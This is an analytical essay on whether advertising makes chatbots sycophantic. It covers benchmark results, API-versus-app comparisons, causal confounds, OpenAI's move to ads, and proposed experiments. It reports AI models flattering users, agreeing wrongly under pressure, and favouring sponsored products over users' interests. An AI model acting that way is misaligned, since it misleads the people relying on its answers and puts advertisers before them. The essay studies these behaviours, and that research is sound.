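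Chatbots can still flatter users during technical work. Developers have complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, kept telling them they were "absolutely right." These complaints show that users can meet flattery in an ad-free professional product, but not how often, and the phrase may be only a verbal habit. Running the code exposes some cases where the model wrongly agreed with the user, but it does not detect compliments, and design judgements in code review are harder to check. Similarly, a lawyer who asks whether an argument is persuasive may not find out until a judge rules on it.

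Medicine provides some measurements. *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026) tested advice on dementia care, scoring each answer from 0 to 7 for how well it covered matters such as the risk of deception and the needs of the individual patient. As the prompts put more pressure on the model to agree, the average scores fell:

| Model | Least pressure | Most pressure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
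| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| Mistral Large | 6.0 | 0.2 |

Mistral sells mainly to businesses, but its model, Mistral Large, had the largest fall in score and gave largely uncritical help under the most pressure. However, its score rose from 3.0 at the third of the five pressure levels to 5.4 at the fourth, so the wording of a prompt probably mattered as well as its pressure.

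Open-weight models can also be sycophantic on medical questions. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) tested two families, Qwen 3 and Llama 3, with a score that corrects for models that change their answers erratically. The smallest models were highly sycophantic, and larger ones were much less so. Llama's 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models were still more sycophantic than Qwen models of similar size. Sycophancy therefore varied even among models that anyone can download.

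### The same model in two channels

A more direct test is to send the same prompts to one model through both its API and its consumer app. Klem and Peters did this in April and May 2026 with four models, using 1,000 posts and 1,000 pairs from ELEPHANT. They started a new conversation for every prompt and repeated each one three times in the app. The pooled score in the table combines their four measures: validation, avoidance of direct criticism or guidance, acceptance of the user's account, and clearing both sides of a dispute.

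| Model | Clears both sides, API | Clears both sides, app | Pooled score, API | Pooled score, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% | 68.3% | 60.5% |

The figures for clearing both sides are more reliable because they come directly from one-word verdicts. GPT-4o judged the other three measures, and it agreed only weakly with people. In a sample of 100 answers, it labeled 53% as accepting the user's account of events, while two human annotators labeled 31% and 36% that way.

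Three of the four apps were more sycophantic than the corresponding API. Studies that use only APIs may therefore underestimate the flattery that most users of those apps receive. Advertising cannot explain the whole pattern, since Claude had no ads in either channel. Klem and Peters suggest that companies instruct their apps to be warm and supportive, but could not isolate the effect of those instructions.

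DeepSeek showed the reverse pattern, with its app clearing both sides 39 points less often than its API. This was the largest difference on that measure, although DeepSeek's two pooled scores were closer together than any other model's. Klem and Peters suggest that Chinese norms of social harmony may have contributed. But the same Chinese company runs both the app and the API, so national culture alone doesn't explain the difference between them.

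An earlier comparison also gave mixed results. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the API versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5 that OpenAI had tuned for ChatGPT with the models on ChatGPT's website in October 2025. The website tests used paid Plus accounts, which had no ads. A simulated user held 20-turn conversations about subjects such as conspiracy theories and delusions of grandeur, and research assistants graded the replies.

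GPT-4o's average sycophancy score was 1.98 per turn through the API and 1.66 on the website, according to Klem and Peters. GPT-5 scored 0.77 through the API and 0.78 on the website. GPT-4o also referred people to outside help 40 times as often on the website as through the API. The product around GPT-4o therefore seems to have reduced some of its worst behavior. Each combination of model and channel had only 14 conversations, so the smaller differences could be chance.

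The date of a test can matter as much as the channel. Results from August 2025 for GPT-5's API version showed roughly ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful behavior. By October, Kirgis and colleagues found roughly the reverse, although the version's name had not changed. Two channels tested a few weeks apart may differ only because the company updated one of them.

Neither study compared the ChatGPT-tuned GPT-4o with a dated API version. Sending both the same prompts through the API would help show whether the ChatGPT tuning made the model more flattering, without the website's instructions and safety features affecting the answers.

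### What the channels share

Developers usually train one set of weights and use it in several products. Lambert describes OpenAI as optimizing "a single, default model for a wide variety of use-cases and users." Each product then adds its own components, such as a system prompt, memory, safety filters or a router that chooses between models. Some products also use a version of the model with extra tuning.

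These layers can change behavior substantially. In April 2026, Anthropic traced complaints that Claude Code had become forgetful and repetitive to a bug in how the product handled the model's earlier reasoning. The bug did not concern sycophancy, but it shows why users cannot reliably judge a model's weights from their experience of a product.

Revenue's effect on flattery can be hard to detect when consumer and enterprise products share the same weights. Suppose a company trains its model to be agreeable to attract consumers, then sells the same model to a bank. The bank's staff will get the flattery too. A researcher who compares the two products may find no difference and conclude that revenue doesn't matter, even though the pursuit of consumer revenue caused the flattery in both.

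If the consumer app flatters more than the API, the cause may be an instruction to sound friendly, which a nonprofit might also have written, rather than the company's revenue model. People on free plans may also benefit when business customers complain that they can't rely on the model's agreement and the company retrains it.

The same problem affects comparisons between ChatGPT's plans. OpenAI shows ads only on Free and Go, but if two plans use the same weights, any change that advertising causes in training also affects customers who see no ads. Comparing the plans could detect only differences in how OpenAI sets them up, such as the system prompt or default model.

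## Is an ad-free chatbot a fair test of the advertising hypothesis?

An ad-free chatbot that flatters its users shows that flattery can occur without ads, but not whether the chatbot would flatter more if its maker sold them. The advertising hypothesis is causal, so a fair test would compare a company's chatbot with ads to the same company's chatbot, at the same time, without them. Nobody can observe both, because a company either sells ads or doesn't. Researchers have to use a substitute for the unobserved case, such as a rival's chatbot or an earlier version, which may differ in other ways too.

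### Three versions of the claim

People who say advertising causes flattery may mean that ads are necessary for it, are sufficient for it, or make it worse.

| Version | What it claims | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Ads are necessary | A chatbot flatters only if ads fund it | One ad-free chatbot that flatters |
| Ads are sufficient | A chatbot always flatters if ads fund it | One ad-funded chatbot that does not flatter |
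| Ads make it worse | A company's chatbot flatters more with ads than it would without them | Evidence that the same chatbot would flatter just as much without ads |

ChatGPT flattered people before it carried ads, and Claude flatters some people without them, so ads are not necessary for sycophancy. This does not rule out the other two versions of the advertising hypothesis. Similarly, some people who have never smoked get lung cancer, but smoking still greatly raises the risk.

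Acemoglu and Johnson come close to claiming that ads are enough to cause sycophancy, because they consider the damage inseparable from the business model. An ad-funded chatbot that flatters users is consistent with their claim but is only weak evidence for it, since its training might have made it flatter them anyway.

Anthropic's case against ads in Claude and the case for taxing digital ads both need only the claim that ads make sycophancy worse. A tax that reduced flattery by just a fifth might still be worth having. Finding that an ad-free chatbot flatters its users therefore does not refute the version of the advertising hypothesis that matters most for policy.

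### How advertising could reach the answers

Sycophancy can arise through at least two chains of causes:

- advertising → targets for return visits → rewards for users' approval → sycophancy
- raters' liking for agreement → rewards that favor agreement → sycophancy

In the first chain, a company earns money when people visit, so it sets targets for visits and trains its chatbot on signals that seem to increase them. OpenAI used return rates to choose HH before it sold ads, so the later steps can happen without advertising revenue. The second chain doesn't require a commercial goal.

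Advertising could also make a chatbot more sycophantic without changing its training, for example if a company released the candidate model that brought in the most ad revenue or rewrote the system prompt to make the chatbot sound warmer. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) recommends strictly separating the teams that optimize ads from the teams that align the model. That could keep advertising from influencing training, but it might not keep it from influencing release decisions and system prompts.

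A company that never shows ads still has a reason to retain users if it sells subscriptions. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models a company that decides, for each query, whether to put an ad in its answer. The company does best by showing an ad only when the immediate payment exceeds the long-term value of an ad-free answer, which comes from users who stay and may later subscribe.

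Advertising might reduce flattery for some users. OpenAI says that ads help it offer more capable models on the Free and Go plans. If those models flatter less than the ones it could otherwise afford to offer, as GPT-5 flattered less than GPT-4o, free users would benefit. The net effect of ads depends on whether this benefit outweighs any pressure they add to please users.

The strength of that pressure depends partly on how advertisers pay. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), advertisers can pay OpenAI per thousand views or per click, and an auction favors ads that are relevant to the conversation. OpenAI said in August that most campaigns included bidding for clicks or for outcomes such as sales (Axios, 2026). When advertisers pay per click, even a short conversation is valuable if the user wants to buy something.

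OpenAI also says that ads cannot appear near sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics. A long, flattering conversation about someone's state of mind may therefore earn no ad revenue itself, but it could lead to some if the person comes back the next day to ask about buying a tent. ChatGPT's ads may give OpenAI less reason than Facebook had to maximize time spent, but they still give it a reason to want frequent visits.

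### When preference training is a confound

Preference training can be a confound, a background cause or a mediator, depending on which chatbots a researcher compares and why their training differs.

Suppose an ad-funded company uses raters who like agreement, while an ad-free rival uses stricter raters because its founders studied sycophancy. The difference in raters has nothing to do with ads, but it affects how much each chatbot flatters. Preference training is then a confound, and researchers should control for it, ideally by comparing companies that train in the same way.

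If both companies use the same raters and settings for reasons unrelated to ads, preference training may produce most of the flattery in both chatbots, but it cannot by itself explain why one flatters more. It could still affect how much difference ads make. An advertising team has little to adjust at a company that trains only on a strict written standard, but a company that already trains on thumbs-up clicks can give those clicks more weight.

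Preference training is a mediator if the company changed it because of ads, for example by giving more weight to thumbs-up clicks to raise daily visits. The researcher must then let it vary, because comparing only companies that give clicks the same weight would leave out the effect ads had through training and could make ads look harmless.

Outsiders can usually see only that two companies train differently, not why. Dates can help, because a training method that a company adopted before it considered selling ads cannot be a result of its ads. If the method changed soon after managers received an ad revenue target, it becomes more plausible that advertising affected sycophancy through training, and internal documents might establish why the method changed.

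### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose three chatbots face the same test, and each score is the share of answers that are sycophantic:

| Chatbot | Sycophantic answers |
|---|---|
| An ad-funded company's chatbot | 48% |
| The same company's chatbot if it had no ads | 40% |
| An ad-free rival's chatbot, trained differently | 25% |

Researchers can measure the 48% and the 25%, but not the 40%, because an ad-free version of the ad-funded company doesn't exist. They can observe only the total gap of 48 − 25 = 23 points. Ads cause 48 − 40 = 8 of those points, and other differences between the companies cause the remaining 40 − 25 = 15.

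Ads are responsible for 8 points of the flattery rate at the company that sells them. Attributing the whole gap to ads overestimates their effect almost threefold. The rival flatters in a quarter of its answers without ads, but that doesn't show that ads have no effect.

The visible gap can even point in the wrong direction. If the rival's training were worse and its chatbot flattered 55% of the time, the ad-funded chatbot's rate would be 7 points lower, even though ads would still be adding 8 points to it.

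Suppose that 6 of the 8 points arise because the company gives more weight to thumbs-up clicks in training, and the other 2 come from a warmer system prompt. A researcher who managed to hold the training fixed would find an effect of only 2 points. That result correctly measures how much ads matter apart from their effect on training, but it would be a mistake to report it as the full effect of advertising.

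The 40% also depends on what replaces the ad money. The company might raise subscription prices, rely on investors, or give free users a weaker model. In the economic model of *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), a limit on ads makes answers less cluttered but also gives the platform less reason to pay for quality on its cheaper plans, and some users can end up worse off. A careful test therefore has to specify how the company would make up for the lost ad money.

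### Were ad-free companies preparing to sell ads?

Defenders of the advertising hypothesis can reply that ChatGPT was never a true ad-free case. A company that expects to sell ads later has a reason to build a large, loyal audience first, so on this view the prospect of ads can cause flattery years before any ads appear.

OpenAI's plans developed over about two years:

- 2024: Altman called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling," as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights recalls.
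- December 2024: OpenAI's chief financial officer said it had "no active plans to pursue advertising" but was open to other sources of revenue, according to Briefly's *From hatred to hiring*.
- April 2025: leaked internal documents forecast income from "free user monetization." MarTech's *ChatGPT with ads* gives the figures as $1 billion in 2026 and nearly $25 billion in 2029.
- May 2025: OpenAI hired Fidji Simo to run its applications business. Simo had led the launch of ads in Facebook's news feed, Digiday notes.
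- July 2025: Altman said, "I'm not totally against ads."
- December 2025: SiliconANGLE (2025) relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI's internal name for its strategy was "intent-based monetization," and that the plan was to make money from users' conversations.
- 16 January 2026: OpenAI announced that it would test ads.
- April 2026: OpenAI was projecting $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

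The forecast leaked the same month OpenAI released HH, so the company was already counting on income from free users when it chose a model partly for its return rate. This makes the defenders' reply credible for HH, but it doesn't show that the people who chose HH had the forecast in mind. "Free user monetization" could also include income other than ads, such as commissions on purchases, although MarTech takes it to mean ads.

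In the same forecast, OpenAI projected total revenue of $125 billion in 2029, with about four fifths coming from other sources. Simo wrote in January 2026 that OpenAI's long-term focus remained on products people and businesses would pay for. A company with that plan would want loyal users even if it sold no ads.

The reply is weaker for GPT-4o's earlier flattery. OpenAI first released the model in May 2024, when Altman was still speaking against ads in public, though his statements may not have reflected his plans. Schneier gives a different reason to think the contest had started early. He argues that OpenAI's search feature in late 2024 and its browser in October 2025 set off a race for data about people's online behavior. However, both products came out after GPT-4o.

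Extending the hypothesis to include expected ads also makes it harder to test. Almost any company with investors and a large free audience might sell ads one day, so hardly any consumer chatbot would count as ad-free. The hypothesis would then be hard to distinguish from the broader claim that the pursuit of growth causes flattery.

However, if expected ad revenue encourages flattery, anything that makes future ads less profitable, such as the tax that Acemoglu and Johnson propose, should reduce flattery even at companies that have not yet sold ads. A company focused on subscriptions would not have this reason to change.

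The best cases for comparison are developers with little prospect of selling ads. One is the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, whose models are also sycophantic. Anthropic has promised to keep Claude ad-free, but says it will explain its reasons if it needs to revisit that decision. The promise makes future ads less likely but doesn't rule them out.

### Most users never paid

Another reply is that ad-free chatbots have not tested what Acemoglu and Johnson recommend, a company that depends on paying users. According to *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million consumer subscribers, or roughly one subscriber for every 18 users. Flattery from a product with so small a share of paying users is weak evidence of what a company would build if every user paid.

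This is a fair objection to using ChatGPT's free plan as a test of subscriptions, but it is less convincing as an explanation of flattery on the paid plans. Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-5 on Plus accounts and found that it was more likely to be sycophantic than to push back. Paying users also fought to keep GPT-4o.

Defenders of the advertising hypothesis can answer that subscribers got a model that OpenAI had built mainly for its much larger free audience. To test that, researchers would need a chatbot whose developer trained it only for subscribers and had no free plan. Even then, subscribers might reward flattery by renewing, as the economic theories of slanted news predict.

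### Might the harm take years to appear?

Defenders can also argue that it is too early to look for an effect of advertising. Anthropic says that advertising incentives tend to expand as a company builds them into its revenue targets and product development. The blogger Reece (2026) made a similar point about OpenAI's promise not to optimize for time spent, writing that once a company makes money from ads, "it's hard not to optimize for more ads." According to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, OpenAI has promised to always offer an ad-free plan but has not ruled out ads on other paid plans.

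If advertising makes a chatbot more sycophantic only after the ad business has had time to grow, a study that finds no effect in the first year of ads is weak evidence about the fifth. This argument is reasonable, since OpenAI's ad business took less than 200 days to reach annualized revenue of $1 billion and the company expects it to grow a hundredfold. But defenders of the argument should say in advance how long the effect should take and how large the business must be to produce it. Otherwise they can explain away every negative result by asking for more time.

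### Crossing training signals with business goals

The most informative experiment would vary the training signal and the business goal separately. Several teams could start from the same SFT checkpoint, half trying to earn as much as possible from ads and half from subscription renewals. Some teams would have to use a fixed training signal, while others could choose their own. An independent group would then test every chatbot for sycophancy.

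The invented company from the worked example might produce these results:

| Training signal | Teams paid for renewals | Teams paid for ad revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed: low weight on thumbs-up clicks | 40% | 42% |
| Fixed: high weight on thumbs-up clicks | 46% | 48% |
| Team chooses | 40% (all choose low) | 48% (all choose high) |

When the signal is fixed, the goal makes a difference of only 2 points, through choices such as the system prompt and which version to release. Giving more weight to clicks adds 6 points under either goal. When teams choose the signal themselves, the ad teams choose the more flattering one, which produces the full 8-point effect.

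If teams with either goal chose the same signal and produced equally sycophantic chatbots, revenue models would matter little. If teams paid for renewals also chose the high weight, the chatbots would flatter a great deal under both goals, and the cause would be the pursuit of satisfied customers in general. If the difference in sycophancy between the two goals were larger when clicks have a high weight, advertising and approval-based training would be reinforcing each other.

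No experiment of this kind appears to have been published. It would be expensive with real users. A cheaper version could use small open-weight models and simulated users, as Williams and colleagues did, but the result would depend heavily on how the researchers decided simulated customers respond to flattery. If those customers renewed after every compliment, for example, the chatbot would be certain to end up flattering them. Teams in an experiment would also have no investors or competitors.

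### Comparing ChatGPT's plans before and after ads

OpenAI's own launch offers a natural comparison. The Free and Go plans gained ads in February 2026, and the Plus plan did not. Researchers could measure how much sycophancy changed on each plan and subtract:

effect of ads = (change on Free) − (change on Plus)

Suppose, again with invented figures, that sycophancy rose from 30% to 37% on Free and from 28% to 31% on Plus. The estimate would be 7 − 3 = 4 percentage points. Subtracting the change on Plus removes the effect of anything that affected sycophancy equally on both plans, such as a new model or new safety rules. It also removes any constant difference between the plans.

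If Free and Plus share weights, this comparison could understate the effect of ads, because ads could raise sycophancy on Plus too. If ads caused the whole 3-point rise on Plus, they would have added 7 points on Free, not 4.

People also choose their plans. Someone who dislikes ads can upgrade to Plus or accept fewer free messages, so the people who remain on Free with ads after February differ from the earlier Free users. If they talk more about relationships, measured flattery will rise without any change in the chatbot. Researchers can avoid this problem by sending identical prompts from test accounts, but those accounts lack the long histories that may influence how ChatGPT responds to real users.

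GPT-4o's planned retirement in the same week could have slightly reduced flattery on the paid plans, making the ad plans look worse by comparison. OpenAI had also announced the ads in January and forecast income from free users the year before, so the "before" period would include any changes it made in preparation.

Outsiders also cannot confirm that two plans run the same version of a model, and a company may route users to different models depending on their plan. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) lists both problems as limitations of its audit and adds that terms of service may restrict automated testing. The "before" measurements also had to be made by February. Kirgis and colleagues ran their tests in October 2025, but they covered Plus and not Free.

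The staggered rollout of ads allows a better comparison. Free users in the United States saw ads from February, and those in the United Kingdom from around August. For about six months, researchers could have sent the same English prompts from free accounts in both countries. This avoids comparing free users with paying ones, and a model update released in both countries would affect both groups. The comparison still cannot detect changes to model weights that the two countries share.

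OpenAI could run the cleanest test by withholding ads from a random share of free accounts, though this would miss any effect of advertising on the model that both groups share. In March 2026 it reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. But Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted a sycophantic chatbot more than a critical one, so stable trust is not evidence that the chatbot has remained as honest as before.

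Investigators could detect that effect only by comparing whole companies or reading their records. The records could show whether OpenAI changed the weight it gave to users' approval, its release criteria or its usage targets after ads began. A comparison could track ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini app and Microsoft's Copilot, which shows ads below its answers. Google said in January 2026 that it had no current plans for ads in Gemini, according to Goldman. Measuring each company's change over time would remove the effect of fixed differences in training, such as the 15-point difference in the worked example. But with only four companies, a single retraining unrelated to ads could determine the result.

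### What researchers have measured so far

No published study appears to compare sycophancy on ChatGPT's ad-supported and ad-free plans. The closest study of the ads themselves is *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, by Lurie, Encarnación, Friedler and Metaxa, which Communicate describes in *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. The researchers held more than 127,000 conversations through 91 simulated accounts representing people with different incomes and ethnic backgrounds. They collected 3,602 ads, all clearly separate from ChatGPT's answers.

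Accounts that represented lower-income people were more likely to receive ads. Each additional $1,000 of household income multiplied the odds of seeing one by 0.98, so an extra $50,000 would cut the odds by almost two thirds (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36). The cause is unknown. A test of flattery that simply compared people who saw ads with people who didn't would partly compare poorer and richer users, who may ask for different kinds of help.

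The reported results do not cover flattery. Scoring the answers for sycophancy could show whether ChatGPT replies differently when an ad appears below its answer, if the comparison used the same prompts and similar accounts.

Klem and Peters compared sycophancy in apps and APIs rather than across plans, but they released software that sends identical prompts through a chatbot's website, which other researchers could use to compare Free and Plus accounts. Their results also suggest how much repetition such a test would need. An app's three replies to the same prompt did not all get the same label in about a quarter of the judgements on validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's version of events. One-word verdicts about both sides of a quarrel were more consistent, with all three repetitions agreeing 91% of the time.

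A small effect would be easy to miss. If two plans both flattered in about 45% of answers, independent samples of 1,000 answers from each would differ by more than about 4 points one time in 20 by chance. The hypothetical 8-point effect would stand out, but a 3-point effect might not. Sending the same prompts to both plans or repeating them more times would reduce this noise.

### Harms that need their own tests

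Even a perfect test of sycophancy would leave most of the advertising hypothesis untested, because a company can hold people's attention without flattering them. The ad-free companion apps that pleaded with departing users held their attention mostly by means other than flattery.

Measuring session length requires records of how long people talk and how often they return, not judgements of single answers. Ads can increase both, because the company may try to keep people talking, or reduce them, because the ads may drive people away. In a study of ways to charge for chatbots, *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026), intrusive ads annoyed people and made them less engaged. If total use doesn't change, the two effects may be cancelling out. A trial could separate them by varying the ads independently of the model.

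Longer use is also not necessarily harmful. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarizes a four-week randomized trial by Fang and colleagues, in which people who chose to use a chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. The version of the chatbot they were assigned made no significant difference. Loneliness may therefore lead to heavy use, as well as heavy use to loneliness. To distinguish these, a trial would have to change how much people use a chatbot, perhaps through daily limits, and then measure how they feel.

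Notifications reach people before they ask anything, so benchmarks that score answers can't measure their influence. A company could switch notifications off for a random group of users and measure how much less often they visit. To learn whether advertising is responsible for the notifications, researchers would also need to know whether the company sent more after it began selling ads, and whether it sent more to users who see ads.

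Manipulation on behalf of advertisers is a separate danger from sycophancy, because a chatbot can steer customers toward an expensive product without flattering them. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how models behave when a company's interests conflict with the user's in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*. Most models put the company first in many situations. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product 83% of the time, even though it cost almost twice as much as the alternative, and GPT 5.1 interrupted a purchase with sponsored options 94% of the time.

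*Ads for Agents* (2026) points out that in experiments on sponsored recommendations, researchers write the ads and instructions themselves. The results are good evidence that current models will often favor a sponsor if a developer sets them up to, but they don't show that any developer has. Auditors could ask a live chatbot for the same product advice before and after a brand begins advertising on it, and check whether the brand appears more often in the answers themselves.
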